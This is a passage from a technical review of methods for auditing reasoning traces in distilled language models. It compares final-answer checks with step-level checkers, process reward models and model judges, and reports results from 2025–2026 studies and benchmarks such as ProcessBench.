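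When a model reasons about supplied documents, a final-answer check may miss even more. In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) had people label every step of 437 traces as faithful or unfaithful to the source text. Of the traces with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% reached the right answer, so a final-answer check would have a recall of about 50%. Pham and colleagues chose traces on which model judges had disagreed, so the figure may not hold for ordinary traces. They also counted a step as unfaithful if it used a true fact that the documents did not support.

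### Traces written towards a known answer

Rejection sampling loses the hardest problems, so developers sometimes show the teacher the right answer and ask for reasoning that leads to it. Every trace kept this way still ends with the right answer. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such traces are as good for training as traces the teacher wrote without seeing the answer.

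Lee and colleagues had Qwen3-8B write reasoning traces for 935 mathematics problems under each of two prompts. One prompt gave only the problem, and the other also gave the answer and asked for a trace that arrived at it. They kept only traces with correct answers and trained two copies of Qwen3-8B in the same way, one on each set. The model was therefore its own teacher, and only the prompt differed. The table shows each student's accuracy in percent, averaged over three training runs, with losses calculated from unrounded scores.

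| Test | Trained on traces from the problem alone | Trained on traces from problem and answer | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 95.4 | 90.5 | 4.9 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 95.1 | 78.9 | 16.2 |
| Minerva (university science) | 48.7 | 38.5 | 10.2 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 71.7 | 44.4 | 27.2 |
| GPQA-Diamond (multiple-choice science) | 37.6 | 40.2 | −2.6 |
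| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) | 54.8 | 54.0 | 0.8 |

Qwen3-8B scored 95.2% on MATH-500 before any training, so the first student kept its ability and the second lost much of it. The loss was zero on the easiest problems and about 20 points on the hardest two of the five difficulty levels. Neither multiple-choice difference is distinguishable from zero. Lee and colleagues think this is because these questions require little derivation.

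When the model could see the answer, 47.4% of its traces stated it in the first fifth of the reasoning, compared with 26.6% when it couldn't. A trace that states the answer early justifies a known result, which doesn't help a student that has to find the answer itself. Traces written with the answer visible were also shorter, but length doesn't explain the loss, because a student trained on traces written from the problem alone and cut to the same length scored 95.0% on MATH-500.

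To find out which traces lowered accuracy, Lee and colleagues trained separate students on the 438 that stated the answer early and the 497 that did not. The students scored 64.2% and 86.2%, respectively. Deleting the line that first gave the answer from each early-answer trace, about 1.4% of its text, raised the first score to 88.8%.

The student trained on answer-visible traces picked up the habit of stating its answer early. On new problems with no answer in the prompt, it did so in 48.7% of its solutions, compared with 36.5% for the other student. The gap was still 9.4 points on problems that both students and the untrained model solved. It shrank to between 2 and 4 points when Lee and colleagues defined "early" by the number of characters from the start instead of by a fraction of the trace, because the student trained on answer-visible traces wrote longer solutions. That student also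 gave no answer on 7.4% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 0.4% for the other.

The MATH-500 loss fell from 16.2 points to 4.3 when the prompt still showed the answer but told the model to derive the result from scratch and state it only at the end. Two more neutral instructions reduced the loss to 1.3 and 0.7 points. Most of the loss therefore came from asking the model to reason towards the answer rather than from showing it the answer.

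The effect also appeared with other teachers. Training on traces from a Nemotron model and a GLM model lowered a Qwen3-8B student's score by 14.8 and 10.2 points, respectively. A smaller Qwen student lost 6.9 points on average, but its three runs ranged from a loss of 16.8 to a gain of 0.2. In programming, where every training solution had passed its tests, the loss was about 9 points. Revealing the answer only for problems the teacher had failed, as developers more often do, lowered the score by 4 points.

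Filtering on final answers could not have removed these traces, because every answer was right. Testing the students' final answers on new problems revealed the harm. An auditor who has only the training traces should therefore ask what prompt produced them. Zhang and colleagues offer a partial safeguard for developers who need the hard problems. They reveal the answer only near the point where the teacher becomes uncertain, then discard the 20% of traces with the most suspicious jumps. A jump is suspicious if the teacher assigns the step a low probability but is very confident of the answer after it.

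### When the teacher supplies the answer key

Many problems have no published answer, so a developer may use the teacher's answer as the reference. The check then measures agreement with the teacher. When the teacher gets a problem wrong, the check flags a correct student answer and passes one that repeats the mistake, so its recall is zero for errors the teacher makes consistently.

Taking a majority vote among several of the teacher's answers corrects only occasional errors. Suppose the teacher gives one particular wrong answer with probability p and the right answer otherwise. With p = 0.2, a vote among 15 independent samples picks the wrong answer 0.4% of the time. With p = 0.6, it does so 79% of the time, and more samples raise that rate. Voting therefore leaves the teacher's most frequent errors in the answer key, and those are the errors the student is most likely to have learned.

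Voting on steps has the same weakness. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) proposes keeping the steps that many candidate traces share and removing the others, on the assumption that most traces do not contain any given error. Voting would therefore keep an error that the teacher makes nearly every time.

A wrong answer key can also spoil a step-level check if the checker sees it. Yeadon and colleagues gave seven model judges 82 physics solutions with wrong answers and told them that each solution's answer was known to be correct. The judges flagged these solutions 66 percentage points less often than when they had the true answer, and 39 points less often than when they had no answer. In 177 cases, a judge had located the first error exactly without a reference answer, but in 98 of these it passed the solution when given a reference that matched the solution's wrong answer. An auditor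 who doubts the key should not show it to the step-level checker.

### Fresh variants of the same problem

The auditor can change the numbers in a problem and compute the new answer with a program. This gives independent answers and can expose rules that work only by luck. *VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) automates the process. A language model turns each problem into a question template, a generator that picks valid new values, and a program that calculates the answer. The program must reproduce the known answer for the original values. After that, each new variant takes one run of the program.

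Cheng and colleagues tested 16 models on original problems and on variants that required the same computation.

| Problems | Originals | Variants | Models that scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.85% | 95.20% | 1 of 16 |
| Beyond-AIME | 58.34% | 57.30% | 10 of 16 |
| AIME 2025 | 79.21% | 72.13% | 16 of 16 |
| AIME 2024 | 84.46% | 70.25% | 16 of 16 |

Scores hardly changed on Beyond-AIME, which is at least as hard as AIME but less widely used. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the AIME scores fell because the models were familiar with the original problems. In two examples, a model solved the original problem, then reused part of its method on new values for which it no longer worked. One model kept treating a grid as square, and another stopped at four cases when the new problem needed more.

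Several variants make it more likely that a bad rule will produce a wrong answer. If the rule changes the answer in a share a of variants, and the student applies it every time, the chance of at least one wrong answer in m independent variants is

1 − (1 − a)ᵐ.

For a = 0.3, one variant exposes the rule 30% of the time and five expose it 83% of the time. The variants must change whatever the rule depends on, so it helps to design them with a specific error in mind.

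The program that computes the answers must also be independent of the teacher. If the teacher wrote a program that simplified fractions by cancelling digits, the program would reproduce the known answer for 16/64 and pass the automatic check. Cheng and colleagues had people with doctorates solve a sample of the variants without seeing the code. The solvers accepted all 209 newly generated variants of AIME and Beyond-AIME problems, which puts the error rate below about 1.4% with 95% confidence. Writing the programs cost about US$100 for all 1,319 GSM8K problems and about US$11 per AIME problem. The method works only where a program can compute the answer, which rules out proofs and most conceptual questions.

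Variants also can't reveal a false step that never affects the answer. In 15 of the 24 physics solutions with right answers but faulty steps, the model corrected the error, abandoned it or made it in a side remark. Finding such errors requires reading the steps.

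## Building and scoring a step-level checker

Checking steps takes more preparation than comparing final answers. The developer has to divide traces into steps, collect examples of correct and incorrect steps, train or prompt a model to judge new ones, and turn its scores into a verdict on the whole trace.

### Dividing the trace

Most developers split traces into steps at blank lines. Yang, He and colleagues (2025) object in *Beyond the First Error* that this separates connected thoughts in long traces and produces so many steps that labelling them becomes expensive. They had a language model re-divide about 2,000 traces by meaning, then fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on the result so that it marks its own steps as it writes. This helps developers who generate new traces, but an auditor with finished traces has to have a language model divide each one and then confirm that it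 has not altered the text.

Smaller steps make errors easier to isolate. *VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) tells its model to split any step that combines two operations, such as calculating one quantity and then using it to find another. The checker could then judge "the sixes cancel" separately from "16/64 = 1/4". But every extra step also gives the checker another chance to raise a false alarm.

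### Labelling the example steps

Human labelling is the most direct method and the most expensive. PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues' human-labelled dataset, has about 712,000 step labels on 98,000 solutions, according to *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025).

Monte Carlo labelling replaces the human annotator with a completion model and an answer key. The model finishes the solution several times, usually eight, starting just after the step being labelled. A hard label marks the step as correct if any continuation reaches the known answer, while a soft label records the share of continuations that do.

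Suppose a trace contains the step "cancel the sixes in 16/64, which leaves 1/4". The completion model continues from that step eight times. Almost no work remains, so all eight continuations give 1/4, which matches the answer key. The step gets a hard label of "right" and a soft label of 8/8, the same labels the valid step "divide both numbers by 16" would get. A stricter threshold can't catch the bad step, because it already has the highest possible score.

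The labels can also be wrong when a bad step usually leads to a wrong answer. After "cancel the twos in 12/24, which leaves 1/4", most continuations end in 1/4, while the correct answer is 1/2. But if the completion model rechecks the division and corrects it one time in ten, there is a 57% chance (1 − 0.9⁸) that at least one of eight continuations succeeds, and the bad step then counts as right. On a hard problem, a completion model that can finish a sound partial solution only one time in ten will fail all eight attempts 43% of the time, and the sound step then counts as wrong.

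Zhang, Zheng and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team explain in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) that Monte Carlo labelling estimates the chance of reaching the right answer from a given point, not whether the latest step is correct. The labels also depend on which model completes the solutions. When Yang and colleagues labelled 1,000 solutions with two different completion models, the labels agreed on only 79% of the steps, and agreement was lower in longer solutions. The method also takes a lot of computing. Labelling nearly a million steps took them about 23,000 hours on A100 graphics processors.

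A model judge labels steps by reading them, so it can in principle reject the step that cancels the sixes. But its labels are limited by its own understanding, so it will approve any errors it shares with the teacher.

Developers can also insert errors themselves, so they know in advance where each error is. In *GPRM*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) add errors of chosen types to correct solutions and have a strong model write an analysis of each step. An auditor who suspects digit-cancelling could make training examples of it in the same way.

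Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, do without both step labels and answer keys. They place a plus or minus sign after each step and read off the probabilities that a language model gives to the two signs. If pₜ is the probability of a plus after step t, the score for a first error at step j is

log(1 − pⱼ) + Σ log pₜ, summed over all t before j.

If three steps have probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.7 of being correct, a first error at step 2 has a log score of −0.33 and "no error" has −2.07, so step 2 is the better guess. The method scores several solutions together so that earlier ones serve as examples for later ones, and it trains the checker towards high joint scores. The trained checker was up to 15 percentage points more accurate at locating first errors than the same base model used as a judge, but it can only draw on what the base model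 already treats as correct.

Whatever the source of the labels, training a checker that outputs only scores is simple. The Qwen team replaced the layer that predicts the next word with one that gives a number at the end of each step. With yₜ = 1 for a right step, yₜ = 0 for a wrong one and pₜ for the checker's score, training minimises

L = −Σ [yₜ log pₜ + (1 − yₜ) log(1 − pₜ)].

A Monte Carlo label of 1 on the cancelled sixes therefore trains the checker to approve that step.

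### What the labels are worth

ProcessBench is the standard test for step-level checkers in mathematics. It contains model-written solutions to problems from GSM8K (grade school), MATH (competition), and OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH (olympiad level). For each solution, the checker must identify the first wrong step or judge the whole solution correct, as human experts did when they labeled the solutions.

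The score is called F1, but it isn't the usual F1, which combines precision and recall. Let E be the share of faulty solutions in which the checker finds exactly the right step, and C the share of correct solutions that it passes. Then

F1 = 2EC / (E + C).

C is one minus the false alarm rate on whole solutions. E is stricter than recall because a faulty solution flagged at the wrong step counts as a miss. A checker that flags every solution has C = 0, and one that flags nothing has E = 0, so both score zero.

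Zhang and colleagues trained checkers of the same size on four sets of labels and compared them on ProcessBench. They took Monte Carlo labels from the public Math-Shepherd set and human labels from PRM800K. They made the other two sets themselves, one with Monte Carlo estimation and one with a judge, both covering the same 860,000 solutions.

| Source of labels | Solutions | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 |
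|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| Monte Carlo (Qwen) | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| Human | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

The human labels gave the best average with the fewest solutions, although they covered only MATH problems. That comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because PRM800K also contains different solutions. The comparison between the judge's labels and Qwen's Monte Carlo set is better controlled. The judge's labels gave an average 6.4 points higher, but did worse on grade-school problems.

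Checkers trained on Monte Carlo labels did worst on the hardest problems. On Omni-MATH, the one trained on Qwen's set wrongly flagged 46% of correct solutions, compared with under 5% for the judge-trained checker. One would expect this if the completion model often failed to finish sound solutions. The Math-Shepherd checker wrongly flagged 5% of correct solutions but found only 4% of the errors.

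Developers used to compare checkers by best-of-N, in which the checker picks one of N solutions and is scored on whether that solution's answer is right. This measure ranks the checkers differently. With eight solutions to choose from, the checker trained on Qwen's Monte Carlo labels picked a right answer 65.9% of the time, compared with 65.3% for the one trained on the judge's labels and 64.9% for the one trained on human labels. Majority voting was right 66.2% of the time. Best-of-N rewards a checker for approving right answers with faulty steps, so an auditor shouldn't use it to choose a checker.

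To fix this, the Qwen team kept a solution only if the judge and the Monte Carlo labels placed the first error at the same step. They kept about 40% of the 860,000 solutions. A checker trained on those solutions did far better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels.

The filter removes the false label on the 16/64 trace because a good judge rejects the step, while the Monte Carlo label is positive. It does not add a correct label, so the checker has to learn that digit-cancelling is wrong from cases like 12/24, where the judge's label and the Monte Carlo label are both negative.

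Zhang and colleagues also tested checkers on the 521 ProcessBench solutions that have right answers but faulty steps. Among the open PRMs they tried, only their own two, which they had trained on filtered labels, located the error in at least half of these solutions. The published averages weight the four problem sets equally, although GSM8K contributes only seven solutions. The last column uses the published percentages to pool all 521.

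| Checker | Published average | All 521 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 58.1% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 53.9% | 56% |
| Qwen 7B trained on PRM800K | 38.2% | 33% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 27.8% | 17% |
| Qwen 7B trained on Math-Shepherd | 3.8% | 4% |

The Math-Shepherd result is close to what we would expect from the 16/64 example. More recent work has not removed the need for step labels. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports that a checker trained on automatically generated pseudo-labels had a very low F1 on ProcessBench, and that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which was trained on a large set of step labels, had the best overall result in the comparison.

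### Checkers that write out their reasoning

A developer can skip training and prompt a general reasoning model to act as a judge. Khalifa and colleagues found this unreliable with the open models of the time. Changing a few words of the instructions could shift the F1 score by 3 to 4 points. Some judges solved the problem themselves instead of checking the solution, and others repeated themselves until they reached the output limit without giving a verdict. Accurate checks were mostly under 3,000 tokens, while many of the inaccurate ones ran to 7,000 or 8,000.

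The checker ThinkPRM keeps the written reasoning but adds a little training. The reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview first checked solutions from PRM800K step by step. Of these checks, 1,000 were kept for training, all reasonably short, in the right format and in agreement with the human label on every step. Several reasoning models were then fine-tuned on them, which took under five hours on a single graphics processor for the largest.

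The 1,000 checks used only about 8,000 human labels. On the two hardest parts of ProcessBench, the 14-billion-parameter ThinkPRM still beat a score-only checker that started from the same base model and trained on all 712,000 labels. This is probably because the base model could already reason about mathematics, and the training mainly taught it to stay on task.

Khalifa and colleagues also tested a looser filter, which ignored the verdicts on intermediate steps and kept a check if its verdict on the last step matched whether the final answer was correct. The looser filter kept 128,000 checks, compared with 65,000 for the strict one, but the checker trained on this larger set was clearly worse at guiding a small model to right answers.

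In the fraction example, a check that approves both "cancel the sixes" and the answer 1/4 passes the looser filter because the answer is right. The strict filter discards that check if a human has marked the cancelling step as wrong. A developer who filters a checker's training data by final answers therefore repeats the mistake that let the bad step into the student's training data.

After ThinkPRM labels one step incorrect, it is more likely to label later steps incorrect too, which Khalifa and colleagues call step label interference. An auditor should therefore trust the first flag in a trace more than the later ones. ThinkPRM also writes out its reasoning, which takes more compute than just producing a score.

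### From step scores to a verdict

The simplest ways to combine step scores are to take the lowest score, multiply all the scores, or use only the score of the last step. Suppose a checker scores the step that cancels the sixes at 0.1 and the trace's two other steps, including the final answer, at 0.9 each. The minimum is 0.1 and the product is about 0.08, so both reveal the error. The last-step score is 0.9, so the trace passes.

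The product also penalises longer solutions. Forty sound steps scored at 0.98 each multiply to 0.45, which would fail a threshold of 0.5. The minimum avoids this and identifies the lowest-scoring step, which makes it the natural choice for an audit.

Zhang and colleagues found that the best way to use step scores to choose among solutions depends on the labels. With human or judge labels, the product or minimum of the scores worked better. With Monte Carlo labels, the last step's score worked better, because each score predicts whether the final answer will be correct and the last prediction uses the most information. An auditor who uses only the last score from a Monte Carlo checker turns it into an outcome reward model. In four open PRMs, the lowest score fell on the final step in over 40% of solutions, which suggests that these checkers were already mostly scoring the answer.

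The threshold below which a step counts as an error is a separate choice, and papers differ on it. On ProcessBench, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* reports the first step scoring below 0.5 as the error. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) uses 0.8 for every checker on VisualProcessBench, which has about 27,000 human-labelled steps from problems with images.

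One threshold rarely suits several checkers. On Yang and colleagues' labelled steps, a checker trained on PRM800K accepted 96% of the sound steps, but only 64% of the steps it accepted were sound. Math-Shepherd's own checker accepted 38% of the sound steps. It is safer to label a sample of the student's steps by hand and use it to set each checker's threshold at a tolerable false alarm rate.

The rate at which a checker wrongly flags sound steps has to be low for long traces. If it flags 1% of sound steps, each independently, a sound trace of 50 steps has a 39% chance of at least one false flag. Checkers that write out their reasoning are also harder to tune, because their scores tend to lie very close to 0 or 1, so moving the threshold changes little. Running such a checker several times and counting the flags gives a finer scale.

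### Traces that correct themselves

Most step labels stop at the first error because every later step is assumed to be wrong too. This assumption often fails for reasoning models, which can correct their own mistakes. Yang and colleagues collected two sets of traces with right answers, one without errors and one with an error that the model corrected. They counted a checker's judgment as accurate if it judged the whole solution correct.

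| Checker | Traces without errors | Traces with corrected errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |

Two labelling rules cover the steps after an error. Under error propagation, a step that builds on the mistake is also wrong. Under error cessation, a step that corrects the mistake or starts a sound new approach is right. If a student model cancels the twos in 12/24 to get 1/4 and continues "so the result is 0.25", both steps are wrong. If it then writes "but 12 is half of 24, so the answer is 1/2", that step is right.

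A reasoning model applied these rules to 1.7 million samples, and the checker trained on them reached a standard step-level F1 of 0.83, compared with 0.77 for the best alternative. OpenAI's o1 model and human annotators provided the test labels. The test traces came from the same generator as the training data, which gave the new checker some advantage.

Another solution is to let the checker read ahead. GPRM gives it the later steps of the trace and its own verdicts on the earlier ones. Without the later steps, the checker located the first error correctly in 49% of cases and picked the wrong step in 38%. With them, it picked the wrong step in 16%, largely because it no longer treated useful detours as errors. But reading ahead may be risky when a trace reaches the right answer through a faulty step. The later steps of the 16/64 trace use the value 1/4 without contradiction, which could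 make the cancelling look justified.

*OPV* (Wu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) shortens the trace before checking it. A language model summarises the steps that contribute to the answer, leaving out abandoned attempts and repeated calculations. The checker then identifies the first wrong step in the summary or reports that there is none. Wu and colleagues trained the checker on about 40,000 expert-labelled solutions, choosing mostly those on which its repeated runs disagreed.

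Wu and colleagues applied the checker to AM-DeepSeek-R1-0528-Distilled, a public set of traces for distillation whose creators had checked only the final answers. The checker read each of 674,000 mathematics entries eight times and flagged an entry if at least six runs found an error. It flagged 53,700 entries, or 8.0%. Experts reviewed 50 of these and agreed with the checker on 44, so Wu and colleagues estimate that at least 7.0% of all the entries have faulty reasoning. With only 50 reviewed, the 95% interval is about 6% to 7.5%, not counting errors the checker missed.

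In 19 of the 50 reviewed cases, the solution had changed the problem or added a false condition. Logical gaps in the existing summaries caused two of the six false alarms, although the solutions themselves were sound.

How to score corrected errors and abandoned attempts depends on the purpose of the audit. If the audit tests whether the student can reach an answer by valid reasoning, it makes sense to ignore both. If the trace will be used as training data, the auditor should check every line, including those a summary leaves out.

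### Running, translating or looking up a step

A computer can check some steps without any judgement. VeryTrace translates a trace into a small formal language in which each step names its premises and its type. A program then runs the calculations, tests mathematical constraints, and confirms that no step relies on a later one. A language model judges the remaining inferences one at a time, given only the premises, the rule and the claim.

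Calculation alone would not catch the mistake of cancelling the sixes in 16/64. If the translation contains the step "16/64 = 1/4", the program gets 0.25 on both sides and passes it. The error is in the reason for the step, so the translation has to include "a digit that appears in both numbers can be cancelled" as a separate inference, and the model judge has to reject that inference.

Translation can therefore lose the error before any checking begins. Zhong and colleagues worried that a translator that reads the trace will leave out a condition the trace violates, making the trace look consistent with the problem. Their system extracts the facts and constraints from the problem alone before translating the trace. They measured the benefit by letting a model revise its answers after each failed check. Separate extraction raised success on robot planning tasks from 88% to 95%. It made a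 difference of one problem on a set of 30 competition problems, and results were slightly worse on questions about family relationships.

The extraction step protects the problem statement, but a translator can still tidy up the trace. Zhong and colleagues had a model rate the faithfulness of 400 translations from 1 to 10. The average was 7.72 when the final verdict on the trace was right and 7.55 when it was wrong, a gap too small to help an auditor pick out bad translations.

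As a standalone checker, VeryTrace passed 9.7% of faulty solutions and flagged 11.4% of sound ones, but these figures cover only the grade-school part of ProcessBench. The program itself ran 81% of the calculation checks on competition mathematics but only 3% on the family questions, and a language model did the rest. Proof assistants such as Lean give stronger guarantees, but someone has to translate every statement into their formal language, which is often impractical for problems written in ordinary words.

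When a student reasons from documents, the checker can compare each claim with them. This suits students that have picked up a teacher's confident manner but not its knowledge. In *SAFE* (2026), a verifier compares each proposed step with the source passages while the model is writing. If it finds an error, it explains the problem and the model revises the step. For an audit, the verifier should only report errors, because correcting them would hide the mistakes the student makes on its own.

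*Where Search Agents Go Off the Rails* (Jeon, Yoo and Lee, 2026) describes GraphRail, which checks finished traces from models that search for documents. GraphRail turns the question, the documents and the reasoning into triples such as (Sydney Harbour Bridge, opened in, 1932). A claim is unsupported if no document gives a matching triple, and in conflict if a document gives a different value. GraphRail checks each claim only against documents the model had found before making it, so a lucky guess doesn't count as supported if the model finds the evidence later.

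In these traces, correct answers often rested on poor evidence. On the 2WikiMultihopQA question set, only 45% of a search model's correct answers came from error-free reasoning.

GraphRail's main result is high recall. On HotpotQA, another question set, it flagged 96% of the faulty traces from that search model, compared with 56% for a GPT-4.1-mini judge. But only 58% of GraphRail's flags were correct, when 55% of all the traces were faulty. Calculated from the published figures, its false alarm rate was 84%, or about 190 of 226 sound traces. The judge's rate was 14%.

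Jeon and colleagues rank the checkers by F6, a score that weights recall far more heavily than precision. GraphRail scores 94.3 in this test, but flagging every trace would score 97.8. The evidence therefore shows only that GraphRail flags far more traces than the judge, not that it is a better checker. Extraction errors could cause some of the false alarms, because a sound claim looks unsupported whenever the program fails to extract the matching fact from a document.

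### ProcessBench scores in late 2026

GPRM, from November 2026, reports some of the most recent ProcessBench results, and its larger version averages 75.8. Two older checkers in the table score higher. The last two columns give results on Omni-MATH, the hardest part of the test, because the average doesn't show the false alarm rate.

| Checker | Type | Average F1 | Errors located, Omni-MATH | Correct solutions wrongly flagged, Omni-MATH |
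|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | Model judge | 87.9 | 75% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Scores only | 78.3 | 65% | 21% |
| GPRM-14B | Written analysis | 75.8 | 73% | 22% |
| GPRM-4B | Written analysis | 74.3 | 70% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Scores only | 73.5 | 55% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | Model judge | 61.9 | 45% | 34% |

All the general models in GPRM's comparison date from 2024. The best judges of late 2026 are far stronger at mathematics than o1-mini, so they very probably score above 87.9. Small trained checkers are still useful when an auditor has millions of steps to check and can't afford to run a frontier model on each one.

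High scores on ProcessBench are less informative than they used to be. Wu and colleagues found that most reasoning models from 2025 scored above 90 F1 at detecting whether a ProcessBench solution contained any error. They used the standard F1, so their figures aren't comparable with those in the table. They think the test has become easy because its solutions came from models that didn't reason at length and made more elementary mistakes.

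Scores were much lower on the paper's own test, OPV-Bench, which has about 2,200 expert-labelled solutions to more varied problems. Judging without a reference answer, the open model gpt-oss-120b scored 75.4 at detecting whether a solution contained any error, down from 94.2 on ProcessBench, and 64.1 at identifying the exact step, down from 80.3.

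## Which check finds more inherited errors

With a sound answer key, the recall of a final-answer check is the share of faulty solutions that end in a wrong answer. Call this share a. A step-level check with recall r finds more when

r > a.

It helps to split r in two. Let w be the step-level check's recall on faulty solutions with wrong answers, and h its recall on faulty solutions with right answers. Then r = aw + (1 − a)h, and the condition becomes

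(1 − a)h > a(1 − w).

The left side counts the errors that only the step-level check finds, and the right side counts the wrong answers that it misses. With w = 0.8 and h = 0.6, the step-level check has a recall of 76% when a is 0.8, compared with 80% for comparing answers. When a is 0.5, the step-level check finds more, with a recall of 70% against 50%.

Published results differ on which check finds more errors. In the physics solutions that Yeadon and colleagues labelled, checking final answers would catch 78% of the flawed solutions. Their eight model judges, working without the reference answers, had an average balanced accuracy of 0.637. Balanced accuracy is the mean of recall (the share of flawed solutions caught) and the share of sound solutions passed, so a judge with that score could catch 78% of the flawed solutions only by also flagging about half of the sound ones.

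Olympiad mathematics gives the opposite result. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, had graduate students with competition experience check solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. Of 146 problems with a definite answer, the models got 117 right, but the reasoning was sound in only 58. That leaves 88 faulty solutions, of which 29 had wrong answers, so a was 33%. Four models then checked the solutions step by step, and the weakest had a standard F1 score of 57.6. A score that high requires a recall of at least 40%, whatever the precision, so all four found more faulty solutions than an answer check would. (The F1 scores also cover 58 proofs, which have no final answer to compare.)

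The contrast comes partly from how the studies define an error. Guo and colleagues' annotators rejected solutions with logical gaps or unjustified conclusions, but Yeadon and colleagues' standard allowed these flaws. Under a stricter standard, more right answers have faulty steps, so a is lower and the step-level check can more easily outperform the answer check.

### Feedback on answers and feedback on steps

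Research on this question began with training models rather than auditing them. Uesato and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model on grade-school problems, using feedback on either final answers or steps. For each version, human annotators then read 200 solutions with right answers and looked for wrong steps. One problem asked how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model correctly got 6 masks a day, then doubled this to reach the right answer, 12, but its stated reason for doubling was that "there are 2 days in a day".

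The paper's headline result is that such cases fell from 14.0% to 3.4% of right answers. This fall should not be credited to feedback on steps, because the two figures come from very different systems. The 14.0% comes from an earlier, larger Google model that was not fine-tuned for the task, and the 3.4% comes from a model whose reward model had learned only from final answers. The table shows closer comparisons, all with the same base model and a reward model choosing among 96 solutions.

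| How the model learned | Reward model | Wrong answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own solutions, kept if the answer was right | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Human-written solutions, then training against the ORM | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human-written solutions, then training against the PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

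Filtering solutions by answer left far more faulty steps than imitating human solutions, although the answers were nearly as accurate. The choice between an ORM and a PRM made little difference. The estimates are rough because the 12.4% figure would fall to 2.1% if both annotators had to see an error and rise to 22.8% if one was enough.

The ORM did well because it had learned to judge steps. Its predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but only 77% of the time with the answer-based labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier than working out the answer. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers.

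Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with harder problems and many more step labels. Choosing among 1,860 solutions for each problem, their PRM picked one with the right answer 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the ORM and 69.6% for majority voting. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the PRM scored 72.9% and the ORM 63.8%.

The two reward models had been trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller, controlled experiment in which they trained reward models on identical solutions with three kinds of labels. Labels for each step worked best, followed by a single label from the large PRM for the whole solution, then a single label from checking the final answer. They attribute the gap between the last two to solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning, which the final-answer check marks as correct.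 The experiment is good evidence that step labels make better training data, but it doesn't measure how many bad steps a PRM finds, because every score is a best-of-N result.

### A medical student with better answers and worse steps

Jiang and colleagues audited a distilled student's reasoning steps directly. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on traces that DeepSeek-V3.2 had written for questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, then tested it on 1,273 new questions. They split one of the student's traces per question into steps and submitted each step separately to Kimi-K2.6, a judge from a different company than the teacher or the student. The judge was given the question and the correct answer, and was told to look only for factual errors and ignore tone and confidence. The error rates exclude steps that the judge labeled uncertain.

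| | Untrained student | Distilled student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, by vote of 64 samples | 74.7% | 84.4% | not reported |
| Steps judged wrong | 30.6% | 50.3% | 17.3% |

This student's steps had become much less accurate, but an auditor who looked only at its answers would have approved it. Its confidence had even become a better guide to whether it was right. Even on the 784 questions that both versions answered correctly in the audited trace, the share of wrong steps rose from 22.1% to 37.5%. Averaged by question, the rise was 12.1 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 10.2 to 14.1.

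The judge marked 4,113 of the distilled student's steps as wrong. At least 1,770 of them (43%) were in solutions with correct final answers, so checking only final answers could have led an auditor to at most 57% of the steps marked wrong.

A model judge might be biased against the distilled student's writing style, which is more like prose and less like a numbered outline, so Jiang and colleagues repeated the audit in several ways.

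| Version of the audit | Untrained student | Distilled student |
|---|---|---|
| Judge not shown the right answer | 28.8% | 46.2% |
| The two students' writing styles swapped | 26.1% | 47.7% |
| Traces split by sentence | 60.1% | 77.5% |
| GLM-4-32B as judge | 9.7% | 17.3% |
| Hunyuan-A13B as judge | 18.2% | 26.0% |
| Clinical expert | 27.4% | 40.7% |

The direction of the effect never changed, but the levels varied widely. GLM and Hunyuan declined to judge more than half of the steps. The expert, who did not know which model had written each of the 150 steps, found errors in an estimated 2.4% of the teacher's steps. The expert's review is the best evidence that the effect isn't an artefact of using model judges, though it rests on one reader and a small sample.

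Jiang and colleagues used the same recipe with other students and subjects, and the effect did not always appear. The table shows each student before and after distillation.

| Student and test | Right answers | Steps judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, medical licensing | 74.6% → 80.8% | 31.5% → 37.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, medical licensing | 81.8% → 84.2% | 22.8% → 30.6% |
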